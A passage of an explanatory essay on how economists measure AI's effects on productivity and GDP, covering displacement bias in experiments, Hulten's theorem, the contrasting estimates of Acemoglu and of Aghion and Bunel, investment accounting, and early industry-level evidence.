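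*Limiting Bias from Test-Control Interference in Online Marketplace Experiments* (2020) shows the same trade-off in simulations based on Airbnb listings. Randomising groups of similar listings reduced bias by up to 62%, but it made the estimates vary much more from one simulated experiment to the next. A company that can run only one small experiment may therefore have to choose between a precise estimate that is too high and a less biased one that is too imprecise to use.

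The better design also has to detect a smaller effect. For the 100 sellers, subtracting displacement reduces the gain from 21% to 3%. Because the sample needed grows with the square of the precision required, detecting a gain one seventh as large takes about 49 times as many observations. A study that finds "no significant displacement" may therefore have been too small to detect it. Researchers should report how large a loss their results can rule out and compare it with the loss that would cancel the users' gain.

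Customers can also cross market boundaries. In Kenya, the nearest other market in the study was on average 5.9 kilometres away, so customers could have switched markets. McKenzie and Puerto found that customers spent an average of 71% of their food budget in their local market, and that the main results held when they excluded markets within five kilometres of another. Many AI users sell online to the whole country and have no such boundary. Grouping sellers by product may work better than grouping them by place, but customers can switch between products too. Someone shopping for a birthday present, for example, might choose between a book and a scarf.

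Finally, the answer can depend on when the study ends. In France, the benefit visible at eight months had disappeared by 12 months. In Kenya, untrained women's weekly sales were about 8% lower after one year, a possible sign of displacement, but the loss had disappeared after three years. Waiting three years is difficult with AI because the tool may be obsolete by then. Researchers can let participants upgrade to newer versions, but they then measure the effect of access to AI in general rather than to any one product.

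An experiment across 200 cities is worth running only when the claim requires it, such as a claim that AI enlarged a market. It isn't needed to show that AI helped one worker write faster. Where an experiment is impossible, researchers can use the rival-exposure test to look for displacement, though it needs stronger assumptions.

| Claim | Least demanding design that could support it | What could still go wrong |
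|---|---|---|
| AI makes a person faster at a task | Randomise tasks or workers | Colleagues may have to do extra work |
| AI raises a team's output | Randomise whole teams and count everyone's work | Work may move to other teams |
| A firm gains by adopting AI before its rivals | Randomise AI among a small share of firms | The gain may shrink or vanish as rivals adopt it |
| A shop's extra sales don't come from its other products or later purchases | Randomise customers and track everything they buy for months | The sales may come from other shops |
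| AI users don't take sales from non-users in their market | Treat some sellers in randomly chosen markets, and compare the untreated ones with sellers in markets without AI | The study may be too small to detect the loss |
| AI increases a market's total sales in the short run | Switch AI on and off for the whole market at random | Customers may only be changing when they buy |
| AI increases a market's total sales in the long run | Randomise whole markets and follow all sellers for several years | Sales may come from other markets |
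| The gain survives as more firms adopt AI | Use a saturation design with several shares, including 0% and 100% | The treated firms may be too small a part of the real market |
| Losing access to AI reduces a country's output | Compare national output before and after a long, well-enforced ban with output in similar countries | Firms may find substitutes, and work may move abroad |

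## Adding up from firms to the whole economy

Economists estimate AI's general equilibrium effect, meaning its effect once prices, rivals, workers and customers have all adjusted, either by building a national figure out of smaller ones or by looking for AI's influence in national statistics. They cannot test it by giving AI to a random half of the world's countries and keeping it from the rest.

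### Why adopters' gains can't be summed

Multiplying the average gain at firms that use AI by their share of the economy can overstate the gain to the whole economy. If those firms take customers from rivals, the estimate is too high because it leaves out what the rivals lose. It could be too high even without this business stealing, because growing firms also take workers from other firms.

Suppose a country has 1,000 workers who each produce $100 of output a day. Firms employing 300 of them adopt AI, and output at those firms rises by 10%, from $30,000 to $33,000. These firms also hire 15 people away from other firms, where output falls by $1,500. National output therefore rises from $100,000 to $101,500, or 1.5%. Multiplying the adopters' 10% growth by their 30% share of the economy would give a gain of 3%, because that calculation leaves out the loss at other firms. The same problem arises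 with the fast-growing AI users in Ramp's data, since many of the people they hired would presumably have been working somewhere else.

Adding up firms' revenue causes further errors. If a law firm pays $1 million for AI and charges its clients $1 million more to cover it, the total counts that money twice, once in the AI company's revenue and once in the law firm's. And if competition leads firms that adopt AI to pass the savings on to customers, their revenue may not rise at all.

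### Hulten's theorem

A better method starts from the resources that AI saves. The economist Charles Hulten proved in 1978 that, in an efficient economy, a small productivity improvement in one industry raises national total factor productivity (TFP) by the size of the improvement times the industry's sales as a share of GDP. For tasks, the equivalent is:

Gain in TFP ≈ affected tasks' share of the economy × average cost saving on those tasks

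If a country with a GDP of $1,000 billion spends $20 billion on bookkeeping and AI cuts that cost by 25%, it frees $5 billion of labour and other resources. People can use these to produce $5 billion of something else, so total factor productivity rises by about 0.5%. This figure doesn't depend on which firms adopt AI first or whose customers switch, because it measures resources saved rather than sales taken from competitors.

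The theorem holds under much the same conditions as the cement plant example. Prices have to reflect costs, and the freed resources have to go to an equally valuable use. If the bookkeepers spend a year out of work, the country loses what they would have produced. The change also has to be small enough that each task's share of the economy stays about the same.

### How the same formula gives 0.66% and 6.8%

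Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, used this approach to estimate the gain from AI over ten years. The calculation has four inputs:

TFP gain = share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those that are profitable to automate × saving in labour costs × labour's share of costs

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066, or 0.66%

The first two inputs mean that AI affects 4.6% of the economy's tasks. The last two mean that it cuts the total cost of those tasks by about 14%. Together they imply a gain of less than 0.07 percentage points a year, which Acemoglu considers an upper limit because the experiments behind the cost savings covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn. Allowing for harder tasks reduces the ten-year gain to 0.53%.

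Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put their own inputs into the same formula. MIT Stone Center's online calculator, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, lists both sets of inputs. The last column here shows how Acemoglu's result changes when only one input is replaced with Aghion and Bunel's value.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Acemoglu's result with only this input changed |
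|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 1.99% |
| Share of those that are profitable to automate | 23% | 50% | 1.44% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 0.98% |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 0.71% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | |

Most of the tenfold difference comes from the share of the economy that AI affects, which Acemoglu puts at 4.6% and Aghion and Bunel put at 30%. Their estimates of the savings on each task differ much less.

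The 6.8% is a central estimate, equal to 0.68 percentage points a year. Aghion and Bunel's full range runs from 0.07 points, which is essentially Acemoglu's answer, to 1.24 points. Reaching 1.24 with the savings and labour share in the table would require firms to use AI profitably on about 54% of the economy's tasks. Aghion and Bunel's separate estimate, based on the effects of past technological revolutions, is 0.8 to 1.3 points a year.

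Both sets of inputs date from 2024, and some were already weakly supported then. Acemoglu's 23%, for instance, comes from Svanberg and colleagues' study of when computer vision would be cheaper than human workers, and there's no strong reason to expect the same figure for AI that writes or programs. AI can also do far more now than it could in 2024, which makes the low inputs harder to defend.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent inputs, but as scenarios, not a forecast. The Anthropic Institute, which belongs to an AI company, published it. In the modest scenario, AI affects 4% of tasks and raises TFP by 0.7% over six years, close to what Acemoglu expected over ten. In the extreme scenario, AI affects 30% of tasks, the same share as in Aghion and Bunel's central estimate, but saves much more on each task and raises TFP by 13.4%.

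### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts savings on existing tasks, so it leaves out new products. If AI helps a laboratory find a drug for an untreatable disease, there was no earlier spending on that drug to reduce, so the formula counts no saving. According to MIT Sloan, Acemoglu names only two changes that would make a considerable difference to his estimates. One is AI becoming better at making discoveries, such as new materials and drugs, and the other is AI affecting a larger fraction of tasks within ten years.

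Faster research can also raise productivity year after year, whereas the formula counts a saving once. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) say that AI already appears to be speeding up research. Their examples include OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics and the use of AlphaFold to study proteins. Such results add to GDP only when someone turns them into something useful, which may take years.

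Machines also keep improving after they take over a task. Jones and Tonetti show that if firms automate a task at the moment when a machine becomes as cheap as a person, the switch saves nothing. The gain comes later, because machines improve faster than people, historically by at least five percentage points a year. Suppose a person and a machine can each do a job for $100 today, and the machine's cost then falls by 5% a year while the person's stays the same. After ten years, the machine costs about $60. The formula gives a gain of zero if economists use today's saving and a large gain if they use the saving ten years from now, so its accuracy depends on how well they can predict the cost of AI.

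Large changes in productivity also break the assumption that each task's share of the economy stays the same. Imagine 50 people who write software and 50 who cut hair, in a place where customers always want equal amounts of both. If software productivity triples, 25 people can write enough software to match the haircuts the other 75 produce, and total output rises by 50%. If it triples again, output rises by only 20%, because most people now cut hair and are no more productive than before. Economists call this a Baumol effect. Further gains in software productivity would instead matter more if customers responded to cheaper software by spending a larger share of their money on it.

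*Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) allows for such shifts by projecting gains for 65 US industries and combining them in a model of the whole economy. It finds that AI could add up to 0.9 percentage points a year to TFP growth over the next decade, with the largest gains in knowledge-intensive services. The model handles large, uneven gains better than a single average does, but it still depends on guesses about how widely firms will use AI.

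TFP also omits the unpaid benefits that chatbot users get, and it doesn't subtract harm to people outside the transaction.

### When harmful tasks raise GDP

Some new uses of AI, such as algorithms that manipulate users into spending more time online, might make money while leaving people worse off. Acemoglu gives an illustrative case in which such products raise GDP by 2% but lower welfare by 0.72%.

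The numbers come from a social media experiment by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues. US college students wanted to be paid about $53 on average to leave TikTok or Instagram for a month while everyone else stayed, but they would have paid about $19 for everyone, including themselves, to leave. Many students apparently used the apps mainly because others did. For each $53 of private value, the group was $19 worse off, a ratio of −0.36. Multiplying 2% of GDP by −0.36 gives −0.72% of GDP.

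This calculation assumes that the answers of a few students about two apps apply to a whole class of AI products that may never exist on that scale. It also treats the $53 as a guide to what such products add to GDP, although the students weren't paying for their accounts and GDP doesn't include what they would have demanded to give them up. *contra acemoglu on ai*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that Acemoglu gives no evidence that AI's harms will resemble those of social media or that harmful new tasks will outweigh good ones. That is a fair objection to the numbers, though the 0.66% includes neither kind of new task.

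Spending on AI can count in GDP even when it leaves the buyers no better off. If two salespeople competing for a bonus each paid for AI, their spending would count, although neither would be worse off if both stopped using it.

### Spending on AI and productivity from AI

AI can raise GDP before anyone has used it to produce anything, because GDP includes investment:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

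If a company spends $10 billion on a US data centre, including $7 billion on imported chips, investment rises by $10 billion, imports rise by $7 billion, and US GDP rises by $3 billion, even if the data centre never attracts a customer. The $3 billion isn't a measure of value created, because the electricians and concrete might otherwise have gone into housing.

Growth figures can be even more misleading, because they depend on the change in spending. Suppose the company spends $5 billion the next year, with the same share on imports. Its investment now adds only $1.5 billion to GDP, so it reduces growth by $1.5 billion. Yet the company has 50% more computing capacity than it had a year earlier.

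*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve research note, estimates this contribution by adding up investment in software, data centres, power facilities and computer equipment, then adjusting for trade in the equipment. Without that adjustment, chips made in Asia would be counted as US output. From the start of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026, these categories contributed meaningfully to US growth, but the net amount varied a lot from quarter to quarter. When imports rose sharply, they offset much of the investment's contribution.

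Even this careful version measures more than AI, because the categories include ordinary office computers and software. Researchers can try to isolate AI by projecting the pre-2023 trend forward and counting only spending above it. But Soto and colleagues warn that this projection becomes less reliable over time, as other changes affect investment too.

*Measuring the AI Economy* (2026) instead estimates the output of the AI industry itself. US spending on AI computing grew by more than 140% a year in 2024 and 2025. After adjusting for better chips and algorithms, the paper finds that AI output grew by more than 2,000% a year. These figures measure how much AI the industry produced, so a bank's use of AI to write unread reports would count as much as a hospital's use of it to find tumours.

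The BIS, an international organisation that serves central banks, makes the same distinction. It says that AI's effects on demand are already large, and that its effects on productivity could be more important but are uncertain in size and timing.

The spending can also hurt other buyers. Carollo and colleagues found that demand from data centres has raised the price of memory chips and other inputs enough to increase overall US inflation. Someone who pays an extra $50 for a laptop because its memory costs more has lost $50 to the chip's makers and sellers. Samsung and SK Hynix, both South Korean, supply about 70% of the world's main type of computer memory, so a large part of this transfer probably leaves the US.

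### What national productivity shows so far

US output per hour grew by about 1.5% a year in the 2010s and has grown by about 2.2% a year since mid-2022. Chad Syverson sets out these figures in *Understanding AI and Productivity* (2026), published by the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank. If the faster growth lasted ten years, GDP per person would be about 7% higher than otherwise.

The increase of 0.7 points a year is about the same as Aghion and Bunel's central estimate and ten times Acemoglu's. But it began a few months before ChatGPT came out, when investment in AI was still small compared with the economy. Syverson points out that Americans were starting more businesses and changing jobs more often during the pandemic, which fits the timing better. AI may still be contributing now, even if something else started the acceleration.

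Carollo and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in a paper the Federal Reserve published in November 2026, based mostly on analysis they did in June. They judge that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far and that the recent pickup probably reflects factors that predate generative AI. One reason to expect a small effect is that most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. The researchers still think large and lasting gains are likely in the end.

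People disagree about whether the gains have appeared yet. Imas originally wrote that the benefits found in workplace studies weren't showing up in national statistics, but changed that view in March 2026 after a large upward revision to the data. A revision can show that productivity grew faster than statisticians had thought, but not why.

The national figures also can't rule out a modest effect. If AI added 0.1 points a year, nobody could distinguish it from the ordinary ups and downs in productivity. The J-curve can also hide gains in the early years of a technology, which makes a small effect even harder to detect.

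### Comparing industries

If AI is raising productivity, productivity growth should have increased most in the sectors that use AI most. To test this, Syverson calculated how much each sector's contribution to US productivity growth changed from 2007–19 to 2019–25. A sector's contribution is its productivity growth times its share of all hours worked. He then compared this change with the share of companies in the sector that used AI in 2025, weighted by employment.

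Productivity improved more in sectors that used more AI, but the relationship was weak enough to be chance. This is mainly because retail productivity accelerated sharply although few retailers used AI. Without retail, the relationship is more than twice as strong and much less likely to be chance. Syverson rightly presents this version as risky, because when there are only a few sectors, researchers can often find a pattern by dropping the least convenient one. Retail's improvement also shows how much productivity can change for reasons largely unrelated to AI.

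About half of the 2019–25 period had passed before ChatGPT came out, so sectors may have improved first and adopted AI later. The problem is worse in *AI Utilization and Economic Performance*, which relates US workers' and employers' use of AI in 2025–26 to how their industries performed in each state from 2016 to 2024. AI use in 2026 can't have caused growth in 2018, though a link between AI use and earlier performance could show which industries take up AI.

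Soto and colleagues divided industries into three groups by how exposed their work is to AI. Productivity has grown faster in the most exposed group, which includes finance, information and professional services. But each group's growth rate has stayed fairly steady. A widening gap between the growth rates would be better evidence of an effect from AI, although even that could have other causes.

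#### Sales taken from another industry

An industry's total sales cancel out what its firms take from each other, but not what they take from other industries. Suppose families cancel $80 million of tutoring and spend $100 million on AI subscriptions instead. Sales rise by $100 million in the information sector and fall by $80 million in education. The difference between those changes is $180 million, but the two sectors' combined sales rise by only $20 million. If the families cover that $20 million by eating out less, total spending doesn't change.

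Such shifts can affect productivity as well as sales. A tutoring company that loses a fifth of its pupils still needs a manager and someone to answer the phone, so its output per worker falls. If the industries losing customers use little AI, researchers who compare them with industries that use it heavily will mistake part of the losing industries' decline for a benefit of AI.

National totals also remove this error, except for sales won from other countries. But they combine the effects of AI with those of everything else that changed in the economy, including interest rates, trade and the way people work, and there is no US without AI to compare them with.

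It can also be hard to tell which industry produced a gain. When a law firm uses AI, the gain may appear in the output of law firms or, if the AI is expensive, in that of software companies. Soto and colleagues add that statisticians often estimate the output of services from revenue, so falling prices can distort the result. If AI makes legal advice cheaper and the price index doesn't reflect the fall, the statistics will understate law firms' output.

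#### The information sector

The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that output per worker grew by 13.7% in the US information sector in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.2% in the economy as a whole. The sector includes publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data centres. Its productivity has grown by an average of 7.7% a year since 2010, so the latest growth was about six percentage points above average.

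The sector employs 1.8% of workers, but each produces about four times as much as the average worker, so the sector accounts for roughly 7% of real output. Even if AI caused all six extra points, they would add only about 0.4 points to national productivity growth.

Some of the extra growth may also come from supplying AI rather than using it. A data centre needs few staff for the amount of equipment it contains, so building more data centres can by itself raise output per worker in the sector. That would be capital deepening, and it wouldn't show that journalists or telephone engineers had become more productive. The St. Louis Fed suggests only that the growth might be an early sign of gains from AI.

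### The case that AI is already visible

Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2025), in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, make the strongest case that AI has already affected the official statistics. They argue that modern AI is a new way of making software, so its effects should appear wherever businesses produce or use software. They measure two effects:

Production effect = TFP growth in making software × software's share of output

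Use effect = growth in software capital per hour worked × software capital's share of income

For example, if software makes up 4% of output and its makers become 5% more productive each year, the production effect is 0.2 percentage points a year. If software capital per hour worked grows by 8% a year and earns 6% of national income, the use effect is about 0.5 points a year.

Labour productivity in US non-farm businesses grew by 0.8% a year from 2012 to 2017 and by 2.0% a year from 2017 to 2024. Bontadini and colleagues attribute half of the later growth, and half of the acceleration, to software and software research. Software's contribution therefore rose from about 0.4 percentage points a year to about 1.0. They also attribute more than 40% of the acceleration in total factor productivity to software. In the version published in 2026, they conclude that AI is "already materially affecting"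 official productivity measures.

AI could affect national productivity much sooner than steam engines did, because it can improve how people make software, and software production already accounts for about 4% of GDP in some economies. Steam engines improved quickly from the start, but about a century passed before their production reached 4% of Britain's GDP. Bontadini and colleagues estimate that AI could add as much as one percentage point a year to US labour productivity growth, and about 0.3 points in Europe.

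The evidence that software has mattered a great deal is much stronger than the evidence that AI is the reason. The calculation covers all software, including payroll systems, phone apps and the video-calling tools that businesses bought during the pandemic. Bontadini and colleagues start the later period in 2017 because Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, that year. But few businesses used such models before ChatGPT came out, more than five years into a seven-year period. Other kinds of machine learning were in use throughout and may explain some of the growth.

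*The Macroeconomic Effect of AI* (Blumenfeld, Hazell and colleagues, 2026) takes a narrower approach, examining how AI affects the wider economy through software engineering. Hulten's theorem gives a rough estimate of how large this effect could be. If software engineering cost 2% of GDP and AI cut that cost by 30%, TFP would rise by 0.6%. Spread over three years, that would be 0.2 percentage points a year, less than a third of the increase in US productivity growth since mid-2022. A larger effect would have to come from what other industries do with the extra software.
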